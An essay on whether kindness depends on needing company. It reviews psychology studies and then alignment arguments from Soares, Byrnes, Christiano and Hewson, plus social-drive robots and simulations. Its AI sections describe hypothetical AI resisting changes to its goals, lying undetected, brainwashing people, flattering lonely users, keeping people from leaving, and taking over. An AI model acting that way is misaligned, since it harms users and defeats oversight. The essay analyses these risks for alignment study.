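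These results suggest that people care more about others when they aren't worried about their own bonds. Gillath and colleagues interpret this as one behavioural system, attachment, affecting another, caregiving. On their reading, security removes an obstacle to concern without being its source, somewhat as a good night's sleep makes a parent more patient but isn't why the parent loves the child. The defender can still say that having the need met in the past built the caregiving system, and reminding an adult of a loved one's name can't test that claim.

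### Liking company without kindness

Psychopathic traits, which include lack of empathy, manipulativeness and impulsivity, vary across the whole population, not just among criminals. If the need for company produced concern for others, people with strong psychopathic traits should have little interest in company.

In *Inverted Social Reward*, Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014) gave 505 adults, most of them in the United States, one questionnaire about psychopathic traits and another about what they enjoy in dealing with people. The table shows how their answers to the second questionnaire correlate with their total psychopathy score and with the part of it that covers lack of empathy.

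| What people said they enjoy | Total psychopathy score | Lack of empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Socialising in groups, such as going to parties | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Gaining admiration | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Kind, fair and reciprocal dealings | −0.45 | −0.43 |
| Being cruel or using people | 0.70 | 0.63 |

People who lacked empathy liked socialising as much as anyone else, but they took less pleasure in treating people well and much more in treating them badly. The correlation between psychopathy and liking to socialise was weak, at 0.08. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 53 of every 100 people in the more psychopathic half would also be in the more sociable half, while about 35 would be in the half that took more pleasure in treating people well.

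This is good evidence that someone can enjoy company without caring about people. It is weaker evidence about the need for company, because someone can enjoy parties without missing them. Foulkes and colleagues also cite research in which people with strong psychopathic traits placed less value on lasting friendships and preferred friends who could offer protection or access to sexual partners. Baumeister and Leary describe the need to belong as a need for lasting bonds, so many of these people may have a weak need to belong as well as little concern for others, as the anchoring claim would predict.

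Whether psychopathy counts against the anchor depends partly on what the need is for. If it is for contact, as in most of the mouse experiments, the evidence against the anchor is fairly strong. If it is for lasting bonds in which others care about you, we would have to know whether callous people feel lonely without them, which the questionnaire didn't measure.

Callous people may mainly want approval, but the evidence is mixed. In a second study, Foulkes and colleagues compared how quickly 110 people in Britain reacted when they could win money, represented by a pound sign, and when they could win a Facebook "Like". More manipulative people responded faster for the Like relative to money. The team speculates that approval matters more to them because they use other people. But in the first study, manipulativeness had a correlation of only 0.10 with enjoying admiration, which was no longer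 significant once the team allowed for age.

Research on narcissism offers better evidence about the approval drive. *Narcissism and Prosociality*, a meta-analysis with 111,566 participants, found no significant overall relationship between narcissism and helping. Narcissistic people tended to help in public rather than anonymously, and they reported more helping than they actually did. Wanting admiration evidently changes when and how people help, but it doesn't reliably make them help more.

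### Generosity to strangers

People who need a lot of company but care little about others can't completely refute the anchoring claim, because a defender can accept that the need isn't enough to make someone kind. But if the need is necessary for kindness, nobody should care a great deal about others without ever having had much need for company. Autistic adults, people who like solitude and people who give a kidney to a stranger might seem like good groups to search for exceptions.

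*Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults* (Forbes, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) compared how 37 autistic and 38 non-autistic adults divided money between themselves and others. Participants thought of people at different social distances, from 1 for the person closest to them to 100 for a stranger, and chose among nine splits on each of six questions. They knew that a computer would pick some of their choices and that these would be paid out for real.

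The researchers summarised each set of choices as an angle:

angle = arctan((average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50))

Someone who keeps 83 on average and gives 73 has a ratio of 23/33 and an angle of about 35°. A person who cares only about their own payment has a low angle, and angles from about 22° to 57° count as prosocial.

| Recipient | Non-autistic adults | Autistic adults |
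|---|---|---|
| Closest person (distance 1) | 40.5° | 39.6° |
| Distance 20 | 21.3° | 28.2° |
| Someone they had met but couldn't name (distance 50) | 7.8° | 20.4° |
| Complete stranger (distance 100) | 6.0° | 15.3° |

Generosity fell more slowly with distance among the autistic adults. The difference at distance 50 was large (0.78 standard deviations) and the only one that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Two earlier studies, in Japan and Germany, had found the same pattern, but they offered the same generous option every time, so participants might just have been repeating a choice, a possibility the new design ruled out.

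*Common and Distinct Impacts of Autistic Traits and Alexithymia on Social Reward* found that people with more autistic traits reported less enjoyment of socialising. This tells us little about their need for company, which Forbes and colleagues didn't report measuring, because someone can find social events tiring and still badly want a friend. People with more autistic traits also reported less enjoyment of kind and reciprocal interactions, so the study doesn't straightforwardly describe people with little interest in company and a lot of concern for others.

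Autistic people's generosity may not come from concern for others, either. Forbes and colleagues suspect that autistic people apply norms of fairness more consistently. Someone who shares equally with a stranger because it is fair may not be thinking about the stranger's welfare. Not every study finds more generosity, either. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced social preferences in autism*, asked 16 autistic adults and a matched group to donate real money to 50 charities. The autistic adults gave less overall, and the difference was greatest for charities that help people. The sample was small, but donating to charity is arguably closer to kindness than splitting a payment is.

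A taste for solitude is just as hard to interpret. A teacher who spends all day among children may enjoy a silent evening because she has already had enough company. A hermit may have a low set point, or he may be lonely and put up with it for the sake of prayer. A person with a low need for company would have to stay content through long periods alone, without craving company more and more. Researchers would then have to test that person's concern for others when it brought neither company nor approval, for example with an anonymous gift.

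People who donate a kidney to a stranger are the most convincing examples of high concern. Abigail Marsh and colleagues included them in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, which compares six groups of unusually altruistic people with controls. The researchers measured social discounting, the tendency to give up less for people who are less close. It follows the formula

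*v* = *V*₀ / (1 + *kN*)

where *N* is social distance, *V*₀ is the undiscounted value of the reward, *k* is the rate of discounting and *v* is what a person will give up. Suppose *V*₀ is $80. With *k* at 0.1, a person would give up about $73 for someone at distance 1 and $7 for a stranger at distance 100. With *k* at 0.01, the amounts would be about $79 and $40. The two people treat their closest companions almost identically and differ hugely in how they treat strangers.

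The altruists valued the welfare of distant people more than the controls did. Concern for others explains donating a kidney much better than a desire for company does, especially if the donor never meets the recipient. But the formula doesn't measure how much company a donor wants, so someone with a low *k* might have a crowded house or live happily alone.

### The four combinations

| | Low concern for others | High concern for others |
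|---|---|---|
| **High need for company** | Sociable people with strong psychopathic traits. Fairly well documented if enjoying company counts as needing it. | Probably very common, since many people seem both to need friends and to care about them. Few of these studies measured both in the same person. |
| **Low need for company** | Perhaps callous people who place little value on lasting bonds. Plausible, but the evidence concerns what they value and not whether they get lonely. | Perhaps some kidney donors, autistic adults or people content with solitude. Their need for company has not been established. |

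The best-documented mismatch is high need for company with low concern for others, though the evidence for it treats enjoying company as needing it. The opposite mismatch, low need with high concern (the bottom right cell), matters most for the claim that kindness depends on needing company, but it has the weakest evidence. Generosity alone is not enough to place autistic people or kidney donors in that cell, because it doesn't show that they need little company.

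Researchers could fill this gap without much difficulty by asking kidney donors to spend a day alone, as in the ten-hour study, and measuring how much their craving for company rose. If some donors hardly craved company, this would show that strong concern for others can at least persist in adults who currently have little need for company.

### What adults can't show about childhood

The need for company could help to build concern for others in childhood and then become unnecessary. Hearing plays a part in how children normally learn to speak, but someone who goes deaf at fifty can usually still talk, and among hearing adults, sharper hearing doesn't make anyone noticeably more articulate. Similarly, even if a contented hermit had given away a kidney, that wouldn't show how he became kind.

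A desire for company could be necessary for a child to develop concern for others even if the correlation between that desire and kindness is zero among adults. Suppose a child must want company at a strength of at least 3 to develop concern, and any stronger desire makes no difference. If everyone in a study had a desire between 5 and 10 as a child, its strength would not predict how kind they became, even though none of them would have developed concern without it.

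Even a strong positive correlation wouldn't show that wanting company makes people kinder. Responsive parenting or genes might make a child both fond of company and concerned about others, without either trait causing the other. Following children from infancy would help to establish which trait developed first, but the earlier trait wouldn't necessarily have caused the later one.

Studies of neglected children can't easily show whether kindness depends on needing company or on having had it. Neglect deprives a child of company and care, but the child may still need both intensely. The same is true of the mice that lived alone from weaning and later failed to comfort stressed partners. To test whether kindness requires the need, researchers would have to remove the need for company while still providing it.

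Researchers might be able to test in mice whether the need for company is necessary for kindness to develop. They could silence the isolation neurons from an early age in pups that grow up with their mother and siblings, then stop silencing them in adulthood and test whether the mice comfort a stressed cagemate. The pups would have to get as much contact as other pups, since animals that seek less company might also learn less from it. If they still comforted others normally, the need would seem unnecessary for the development of at least this simple form of care.

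## What an AI without a social need would lack

As far as anyone knows, today's AI systems have never needed company. So if people become kind by needing others early in life, an AI would have to become kind some other way. Researchers who study advanced AI disagree about whether there is another way, though their dispute has little to do with loneliness. Nate Soares thinks human kindness depends on so many details of our history and our brains that a very different mind would probably lack it. Steven Byrnes traces it to innate social rewards, and loneliness isn't one of the important ones. Others think an AI can learn considerate values from people without any built-in social drive.

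### Kindness as an accident of detail

Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls niceness unnatural. He was replying to people who hope that any mind growing up among others would learn to be kind, because being kind would benefit it. They point out that psychopaths haven't taken over the human population, since people are fairly good at spotting those who only pretend to care, so the pretenders do worse.

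Soares answers that kindness was only one solution to the problem our ancestors faced. Kind people had more children than their less kind siblings, presumably because others trusted them and formed alliances with them. An agent can earn that trust by partly adopting an ally's goals, but it could also keep a perfect record of honesty, make its thinking easy to read, or merge with its allies completely. Merging is impossible for people but might be easy for software.

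Even a mind that adopted its allies' goals would have to settle how far to adopt them, how long to stay patient, which kinds of cheating to watch for, and when to be friendly rather than merely tolerant. Soares expects a very different mind to settle these questions differently from humans. For example, people know that power corrupts and can guard against it, but a slightly different kind of power, which nobody would be watching for, might corrupt an AI.

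Soares also thinks empathy may depend on a quirk of human brains. If people model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, then imagining someone's pain can easily cause them pain too. In an AI, many separate parts might serve the functions that pain serves in humans, and its model of people might have little in common with its model of itself. Training that would make a child empathetic might then produce no empathy in the AI. He offers this as an example of how much could differ, not as a forecast.

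His last argument is that an AI might lose its kindness when it examines its own goals. Suppose it is kind to anyone smiling into its camera but indifferent to people it can't see. It could remove the inconsistency by caring about everyone or by caring about no one. The stronger feeling doesn't always win. A man who loves mocking outsiders may give it up because of one small doubt, and an AI might discard its kindness just as completely after thinking about game theory.

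Soares bases his argument on alliances and empathy, not loneliness. If he is right, a need for company would probably do little to make an AI kind, because the AI would still lack the other details of a human mind.

One critic objected that "contingent" would be a better word than "unnatural", because niceness appears often and reliably in nature. The animal evidence partly supports this, since every mammal mother feeds her young and mice groom stressed companions. But mammals share ancestors who already cared for their young, so kindness in many mammal species is much weaker evidence about AI than kindness in many unrelated kinds of mind would be.

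The more serious disagreement is about whether all the details have to be right. Suppose ten features each helped to make humans kind, and another kind of mind has an even and independent chance of having each of them. If kindness requires all ten, the chance that the other mind is kind is

(1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%

If any one of them is enough to produce a little kindness, the chance is

1 − (1/2)¹⁰ ≈ 99.9%

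Paul Christiano, who works on alignment (getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend), holds something like the second view. Soares's ally Eliezer Yudkowsky had listed about ten human peculiarities that might explain our kindness, such as trading favours and using empathy to understand each other. Christiano replied that each seems to contribute separately, so a different mind would probably have its own mix of traits that made it kinder. He meant only enough kindness to make a trivial effort for weaker creatures. He thinks humans would spend well over a millionth of their resources on this, and sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would be a million times less kind.

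Soares replied that most ways of caring about weaker creatures would go badly for them. He suspects that if humans met a young alien species, we would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than give it what it wanted. An AI might likewise reshape people into something it preferred, or ruin them by the way it granted their wishes. Christiano thinks ordinary people would notice that the aliens disliked the help and try something else. The exchange led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that an AI with alien goals would keep people around and warp them instead of killing them.

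Christiano seems right that some trace of concern for people could arise in many ways. But Soares has the better case about concern that is dependable enough for people to rely on, because many more of the details would have to be right. Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%, and he accepts that training an AI in situations where kindness is a serious handicap would eventually remove the kindness.

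### Social rewards without loneliness

Byrnes agrees that an evolution-like search for friendly AI would be a bad idea, but he thinks Soares's argument confuses evolution with learning within a lifetime. Evolution gave people certain innate rewards, and those rewards shape what each person learns to want. An engineer who understood the rewards could choose which to use.

Byrnes works on "brain-like AGI". An AGI (artificial general intelligence) could do more or less any intellectual work a person can, and a brain-like one would learn the way he thinks the brain does. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* argues that even compassion and the love of justice come directly or indirectly from innate rewards. A brain-like AGI would have a place in its code for the equivalent rewards, and programmers could put anything there. If they chose badly, the AI would be callously indifferent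 to human welfare.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes picks sympathy reward and approval reward as the human rewards worth adapting. They are the two friendly rewards produced by the circuit he proposes. He sees basically no use in alignment for the separate circuit that he thinks produces loneliness. On his view, then, an AI that never felt lonely would lack nothing that matters for its kindness.

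Lacking approval reward would make a large difference, which Byrnes describes in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). Someone saving for a car usually feels proud of saving long before they can buy it, because they imagine what their friends would think. An AI without approval reward would save only to get the car. It would resist changes to its goals, since an agent that wants to cure cancer has a reason to keep that goal until cancer is cured. People's disapproval would not in itself give it a reason to stop. It would treat people as complicated objects that can be useful or get in the way.

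A programmer can't supply the missing motive just by punishing bad behaviour. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* points out that a penalty for lying is a penalty for getting caught, because undetected lies go unpunished. An AI might learn to be honest or to lie without being detected. In Byrnes's account, the human reward system partly avoids this problem because it responds to thoughts. People can feel ashamed of a lie that nobody will discover, because they imagine what others would think of it.

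Byrnes doesn't think either reward would be safe alone. An AI with only sympathy reward would want people to feel good, and might strap them to tables and give them heroin. An AI with only a crude desire for approval might brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could adore it more. He hopes the two rewards would restrain each other. Sympathy reward would make the AI care how people feel, while approval reward would lead it to take pride in being honest and respecting what people want. Nobody knows how strong each reward would have to be.

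Byrnes is also unsure whether pride would survive in an AI much more powerful than everyone around it, and he presents his doubts as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that people behave well because they might get caught, and that they "go off the rails" without social contact or with unchecked power. The optimist replies that people care how they would look to Jesus, or even to a cartoon character, neither of whom they could track down and brainwash. Byrnes concludes that such motives can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they are set up in the right way.

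The pessimist's remark about social contact gives some support to the anchoring claim. People who need company keep returning to others who can tell them that they have behaved badly. If pride depends on regular correction, loneliness could help keep people decent without being the source of their concern for anyone. But developers could give an AI regular contact with people whether or not it missed them. Contact is also a weak check on a system that can manipulate everyone it talks to.

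### Why Byrnes would not copy a person

Byrnes rejects "slavishly copying" human social instincts, though it might seem safer to give an AI every human drive, including loneliness, and let it grow up like a child. These instincts normally develop in a human body and culture, at human speed, so they might produce different behaviour in a machine. Some are also undesirable, and he would rather not build an AI with teenage angst, bloodlust or a craving for status.

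He would probably leave out spite as well, by fixing the circuit's friend-or-enemy setting on "friend". The AI could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for the victims. A possible drawback is that an AI that had never felt spite might not recognise it properly in others, because in his theory people recognise a feeling in others partly with machinery that learned from their own feelings.

An AI that had never felt lonely might respond weakly to a lonely person even if it had plenty of sympathy. One possible solution is to let the AI watch people until it forms its own concepts of their emotions, then find those concepts inside the system and connect them to its rewards. Byrnes leans towards this method but hasn't settled on it, partly because those concepts could change meaning as the AI learned more.

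To make an AI honest, he would prefer to start with two non-social drives, a strong dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding things. The AI might then admire people who explain things clearly, and approval reward would make it proud of being that kind of explainer. He thinks something similar happened to him. He imagines a disagreeable, truth-seeking nerd of an AI that works out how to deal with dangerous AI and tells people what it finds. This is his favourite plan, although he says he hates it and expects it to fail.

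### Learning consideration from examples

People who think considerate values can be learned are more optimistic. Some of them hold shard theory, the view that a mind's values are a collection of learned tendencies, each strengthened when acting on it leads to reward. A child who gets a smile for sharing a biscuit becomes more inclined to share in similar situations. With enough experience, many such small tendencies could add up to caring about people.

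*Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities* uses this view against one of the arguments in Yudkowsky's list of reasons why AI is likely to kill everyone. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet people want many other things and often use contraception. Yudkowsky treats this as the one known case of a powerful training process, and it produced minds that want something other than what they were selected for. The reply is that every human life is another case, because a person's reward system trains them and they too end up valuing things other than reward. This has happened billions of times, in slightly different conditions each time.

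These cases are better evidence about learning than evolution is, and they include many decent people. But they all began with human innate rewards, so they show that a crude training signal can lead to kindness, not that any crude signal would. Byrnes could accept them all and still say that sympathy reward made these people kind.

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are a better test of whether the innate rewards are necessary. They first learn to predict a great deal of human writing, which is full of people comforting, apologising to and forgiving each other. A model can learn these patterns without ever having had the needs or feelings of the people whose writing it learned from. Developers then usually adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers, which encourages considerate replies but can also encourage flattery.

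Byrnes thinks language models learn very differently from people. In his view, people copy the habits of those they admire because innate drives make them want to, while a language model copies because its training makes it predict what people write. One of his critics thinks people also learn much of their morality by predicting the culture around them, without much help from innate drives. If so, language models may already be learning kindness somewhat as people do.

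### How far the evidence from language models goes

Existing models are reasonably considerate. Byrnes himself thinks they are basically fine, mostly because they imitate people. *Alignment is not *that* hard* argues that current models understand human values and that current alignment methods work on them, so what remains is the practical problem of making systems robust. A reader replied in April 2025 that the question had always been whether an AI would care about human morality, not whether it would understand it.

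Understanding morality doesn't prove concern for others, but the models usually act helpfully too, and it would be odd to count only their failures as evidence about alignment. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved strangely in 2023 and told a journalist that it loved him, many people became more worried about AI. The later models that did nothing of the kind should have reassured them a little.

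*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* suggests that a model's good behaviour might come from a mix of alien drives and still carry over safely to new situations. Such drives would make the model harder to predict, but today's models already behave reasonably well in situations they weren't trained on. This weakens Soares's case, because it means that concern built differently from ours could still be good enough. However, the evidence so far comes mostly from models that people can correct or switch off, and Soares is worried about models they can't.

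Learned consideration can turn into flattery. Training rewards a language model for answers that people rate highly, so it might learn, like Anna with her friends, to be agreeable at the expense of the person it is talking to.

Lonely users are especially exposed to this. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* reports that people turn to the company's model Claude for companionship when they face persistent loneliness, existential dread or difficulty forming connections. Some long conversations that began as counselling or coaching turned into companionship. These findings show what people want from Claude but not whether it helps them. A reply that makes a lonely man feel understood tonight could make him less likely to phone his brother, and ratings given straight after the conversation would not reflect that.

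Byrnes expects such problems to grow as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, because a system trained this way learns more from success at tasks and less from imitating people. Competition might also favour AIs that are determined and willing to bend rules, because they would get more done in a hostile world. He takes no position on whether language models would stay considerate as they became more powerful, partly because he doesn't expect them to become AGI.

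The three positions have different implications for how models would behave in practice. If models stayed considerate after extensive task-based training, even when they believed nobody could check on them, Byrnes would have less reason to insist on built-in social rewards. If they also stayed considerate after examining and revising their own goals, Soares's argument would look much weaker. Neither result would depend on whether the models ever felt lonely.

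### Do the developers think their models have needs?

A model that never needed company might still have other needs. According to Ars Technica's *AI on the couch* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its report on Claude Mythos that as models become more powerful, they are increasingly likely to have experiences, interests or welfare that matter as people's do. Anthropic isn't sure of this, but it gave the model 20 hours of psychiatry. *Section 5*, a summary of the report's welfare chapter, adds a practical reason to care about a model's welfare, which is that distress might cause it to act against its makers' intentions.

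A model's answer when asked whether it gets lonely is poor evidence either way. A model trained on human writing has been trained on many descriptions of loneliness and can produce a convincing one, and developers can also train it to say that it is content. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, writes that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained how to answer them.

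The social rebound in mice suggests a better test. A model's claim to be lonely would be more convincing if time without users changed its later behavior and contact with users reversed the change. Most chatbots do nothing between messages, so a need has no obvious way to build up.

### What would be missing and what need not be

The table assumes that an AI has no need for company but could have any other motive or ability.

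| | Without a need for company |
|---|---|
| A cost when people are absent | Missing, unless the AI has some other reason to want them there |
| A motive to repair a relationship | Partly missing. Concern is a reason to make amends to someone the AI has hurt, but not to win back someone who is happier elsewhere. |
| A reason to keep returning to people who can correct it | Missing, unless developers arrange the contact or another motive supplies one |
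| First-hand experience of loneliness | Missing |
| Knowledge of what other people feel | Need not be missing, since an AI can learn it from what people write and do |
| A wish for approval | Need not be missing, since it can come from a separate reward |
| Concern for others | Need not be missing, if an AI can acquire it through social rewards or learning |

The most important loss in the table is that being alone would not in itself be bad for the AI. If everyone disappeared, an AI that also had no concern for people might lose nothing it cared about. A need for company would at least give it a reason to keep somebody around, but not to treat that person well or to keep more people than it needed. It might not even need a person, if a substitute could satisfy the need, as a furry tunnel partly did for the isolated mice.

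An AI without a social need would lack one motive to repair relationships. After a quarrel, a man may apologise because he has hurt his friend, because he wants his friend to think well of him, or because he is lonely without him. An AI could have the first two reasons but not the third, which can bring people back together even when each still thinks the other was wrong. People who rely on an AI might miss this kind of persistence, although they could also find its absence a relief.

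### The advantages of not needing anyone

A widower might talk to an AI every evening, then join a choir and stop logging in. An AI that needed his company would have a reason to discourage him from joining, while one that cared about him without needing him could be glad that he did. The need for company also gave a lonely helper a reason to keep the box shut in the example of the trapped companion.

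An AI without a social need would also avoid the effects of deprivation and rejection, such as the aggression of isolated male mice and the hostility of people who have just been left out. People leave conversations with a chatbot all the time, so if each departure hurt it, or if it feared abandonment, it would have far more occasions for resentment than most people do. And if Anthropic is right that distress can lead a model to misbehave, giving it a need that its work constantly left unmet would be risky.

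An AI that needs nobody won't necessarily behave like a contented friend. Sydney's declaration of love shows that a chatbot can sound needy without having been given a need, perhaps because so much human writing is about wanting to be loved. An AI could also turn against people who got in the way of a goal unrelated to any social need. A company that earns more from longer conversations could train its chatbot to make the widower feel guilty about the choir, whether or not the chatbot would miss him.

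## Machines built to need company or to care

Engineers gave a robot something like a need for company in the late 1990s. Researchers have since simulated agents whose own state gets worse when a partner goes hungry. The first design makes a machine's state depend on whether others are present, while the second makes it depend on how they are doing.

### Kismet's social drive

Cynthia Breazeal of MIT wanted a robot that would learn from people as a baby does, so she built Kismet, a metal head with large eyes and movable eyebrows and ears. *Regulating Human-Robot Interaction using “emotions”, “drives” and facial expressions* (Breazeal, 1998) describes its social drive as a number that could be positive or negative. A large positive value, labelled "lonely", meant too little contact with people, and a large negative value, labelled "asocial", meant too much. The preferred value lay between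 them, with an acceptable range around it. When nobody was there, the number drifted towards the lonely end.

A behaviour called "Play with People" moved the number back. This behaviour was more strongly primed towards the lonely end of the scale, but it could run only while Kismet was face to face with somebody. The drive also controlled the robot's expression. Kismet looked happy or interested within the acceptable range and showed signs of distress outside it. If someone came too close or moved about too much, the number fell towards the asocial end and Kismet looked displeased, which was a cue for the person to back off. Discover's *The Robot That Loves People* describes the robot on its workbench, frowning and scanning the room, then raising its eyebrows when Breazeal sat down in front of it.

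Kismet therefore had all three parts of the control system that Matthews and Tye later proposed for animals, as well as a kind of satiety. Breazeal hoped it would learn to "manipulate the caretaker" into satisfying its drives, as babies do. But the social drive did not register whether the caretaker was well. A crying visitor would have counted as company, and Kismet would have looked displeased if she had leaned in too close.

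Kismet's social drive didn't strictly require a visitor, either. In the first tests, it responded to sliders that a person moved on a screen to supply the input that the robot's cameras would later provide. The version that Breazeal and Scassellati describe in *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker* used the cameras to look for faces. If a drive reached an extreme and nobody helped, Kismet went to sleep, which returned all its drives, including the social one, to their acceptable ranges.

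### The need for acceptance in Psi

The psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his group at the University of Bamberg spent decades developing Psi, a theory of how to build agents with several competing needs, including affiliation. In *Die Einführung eines Affiliationsbedürfnisses bei PSI* ("Introducing an affiliation need into PSI"), Detje describes this need as part of a project on how social structures form and change in groups of emotional agents.

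Each need in Psi has a target value, and a shortfall produces a proportional urge. If the reward is the drop in the urge, each unit of contact is equally rewarding until the shortfall is gone, whereas under the squared formula for a homeostatic drive, each unit becomes less rewarding as the shortfall shrinks. Early experience adjusts how much affiliation an agent needs.

Other agents satisfy the need by sending "legitimacy signals", which are signs of acceptance. A Psi agent therefore has a reason to seek out others and do whatever they approve of. It will help its companions if they give these signals in return. This looks more like a drive for approval than a need for company, and an agent that could get the same signals by flattery would have no reason to prefer helping.

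*Group cohesion in multi-agent scenarios as an emergent behavior* (2022) gave simulated agents Psi's structure of needs and put them on a map where they met in a contested area to look for food. It treats group cohesion as arising from the agents' individual motives. That is a reasonable model of why animals stay together, but agents can stay together without caring how the others are doing.

### Seeing a partner's hunger and sharing it

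Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, asked what would make an agent that regulates only its own state start helping another. They based their simulation on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One simulated agent, the Possessor, has food, while the other, the Partner, gets hungry but cannot act.

Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to Low at each step, and Low energy stays Low until the agent eats. At every step the Possessor either eats, which sets its own energy to High, or passes the food, which sets the Partner's energy to High. The simulation restarts if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

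The Possessor learns from a reward equal to the fall in its drive, as in Keramati and Gutkin's theory. Its drive is about 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.00 when it is Low. In some versions the Partner's hunger counts too:

drive = Possessor's own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

Yoshida and Man trained four versions of the Possessor, 20 times each.

| Version | Can it see the Partner's energy? | Does the Partner's hunger raise its drive? | Did it learn to feed the Partner? |
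|---|---|---|---|
| No empathy | No | No | No |
| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes | Yes, often when the Partner wasn't hungry |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes | Yes, more selectively |

Seeing that the Partner is hungry isn't enough to make the Possessor share. Suppose the Possessor's energy is High and the Partner's is Low. If the Possessor passes the food, it runs a 10% risk of becoming hungry itself, which is an expected loss of 0.1 × 2.95, or about 0.3, looking one step ahead. Without the coupling it gets nothing in return, so it eats. With a coupling weight of 0.5, it gains 0.5 × 2.95, or about 1.5, so it passes the food. Any weight above 0.1 would be enough. If both agents were hungry, eating would be worth twice as much as passing, and the Possessor would feed itself first.

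The result held in two larger worlds, where helping again appeared only with the coupling. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from the far end of a corridor and carry it back. In the other, both agents could roam, but an agent that ran too low on energy couldn't move until its partner brought it food.

The Possessor depended on the Partner in a practical sense, because the run ended for both when the Partner starved. But the Possessor's reward included no penalty for a restart, and without the coupling it never learned to keep the Partner alive. This bears on the claim that people are kind because they depend on one another, since dependence has to affect an agent's motives before it can change what the agent does.

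The researchers wrote the Partner's hunger into the reward, so it isn't surprising that the agent learned to relieve it. The more useful finding is that an agent can have full information about another's need and do nothing. *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), by Leonardo Christov-Moore, Man and others, proposed artificial empathy as a safeguard. Yoshida and Man cite that paper for the different ways of implementing empathy, and their results suggest that recognising people's feelings wouldn't be much of a safeguard on its own.

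The coupled agent's motive may still be closer to what Batson calls personal distress than to concern, because the agent acts to lower a drive of its own. Both motives lead to the same behaviour in this simulation, because the Partner's exact hunger level feeds directly into the agent's drive and the agent can't get relief by looking away.

In their follow-up, *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) made the agent work out the Partner's state from its expression. Each agent displays five numbers that depend on its energy. The Possessor learns to read its own energy from its own display, then applies what it has learned to the Partner's. In Byrnes's theory, people read others' feelings in a similar way. In the corridor world, when the Possessor had full empathy, the pair lasted about 2,600 to 2,800 steps on average with this training and about 1,100 to 1,200 without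 it. When the Possessor could see the Partner's expression but wasn't coupled to it, the pair lasted only about 300 to 370 steps.

The method relies on both agents showing hunger in exactly the same way. A chatbot has no expression of hunger of its own to learn from. The agent's drive also depends on how the Partner looks, so a starving Partner that looked well fed would get no help. An agent that could alter the Partner's expression might find that easier than fetching food.

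### Kindness as a training goal

Joshua Hewson, of Brown University, wants to build kindness into language models by giving them a motive to maximise another's reward. In *We Urgently Need Intrinsically Kind Machines*, a paper for a workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Hewson (2024) worries that training on people's ratings teaches a model to seem kind while other motives, such as curiosity or a drive for influence, shape its actual goals.

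For a chatbot, this would work in four steps. The model writes a reply to someone, then writes that person's next message. A program then swaps the names, so that the model is in the other person's position. Training rewards the model as the other person would have been rewarded.

Hewson admits that this assumes people share the model's preferences, and that it ignores third parties. If someone asked the model to help hurt a neighbour, pleasing that person would count as kindness. A related paper, *Combining Theory of Mind and Kindness for Self-Supervised Human-AI Alignment* (2024), extends the goal to the rewards of all known individuals over time, with later rewards counting for less. That would protect the neighbour if he were among those individuals.

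The proposal has a deeper problem with autonomy. Hewson chose to maximise people's reward partly because people value their freedom, so their reward should already include it. But the method uses the model's own reward in place of theirs. If that reward gives no weight to freedom, the model will ignore people's freedom. The model also writes the imaginary reply that determines its reward, so it might learn to imagine people who are easy to please. Hewson's paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how serious these problems would be in practice.

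### Hinton's AI mothers

In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Las Vegas that "we need AI mothers rather than AI assistants." *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’* (Las Vegas Review-Journal) reports that he wants AI systems to keep caring about people after the systems become more powerful than us. According to ABC 17 News, he thinks such systems will find ways around any attempt to keep them submissive. The only case he could cite of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother (Fortune, 2025).

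Maternal care, which Hinton picked, is a better model than loneliness. It responds to what the baby needs, and the animal evidence linking parental care to helping adults is fairly good. But "maternal instinct" covers several mechanisms, and some would be bad to copy. An AI that merely found human complaints unpleasant, as mice may find pups' cries, could stop the complaints without fixing their cause. Mothers also tend to put their own children first, so an AI that felt this way about its users might be dangerous to everyone else. Byrnes's warning against copying human drives wholesale applies here too.

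The comparison with babies also gives us reason to worry, because an AI could care about us sincerely and still treat us as unable to look after ourselves. A baby can decide when its mother gets up at night, but it has no say in where the family lives. Adults expect to make that kind of decision themselves, and they sometimes want to do things that a loving mother would forbid.

### What else would satisfy the need

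A machine built with only a need for company would have a reason to seek anything its detector accepted as company, just as a cloth tunnel partly satisfied isolated mice. If the detector registered conversation, the machine might meet its need without people, by talking to another chatbot or to an imitation of a user that it ran itself.

The engineer could fix this by building a detector that responded only to living humans. But the machine could satisfy that detector by keeping people from leaving. Suppose its set point is 10 and its level is 6, and that an hour of company adds 1 while an hour alone subtracts 1. Its drive rises from 16 to 25 if it lets its guest go home, and falls to 9 if it keeps her for another hour. The drive falls by the same amount whether she is enjoying herself or asking to leave.

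A machine that cared about people could be fooled too, since it would have to judge their welfare from what it could observe. Better measurement would help it, because a perfect detector of welfare would register that the guest was unhappy about being kept. It would not help a machine that needed company, because even a perfect detector of company would register only that she was still there.

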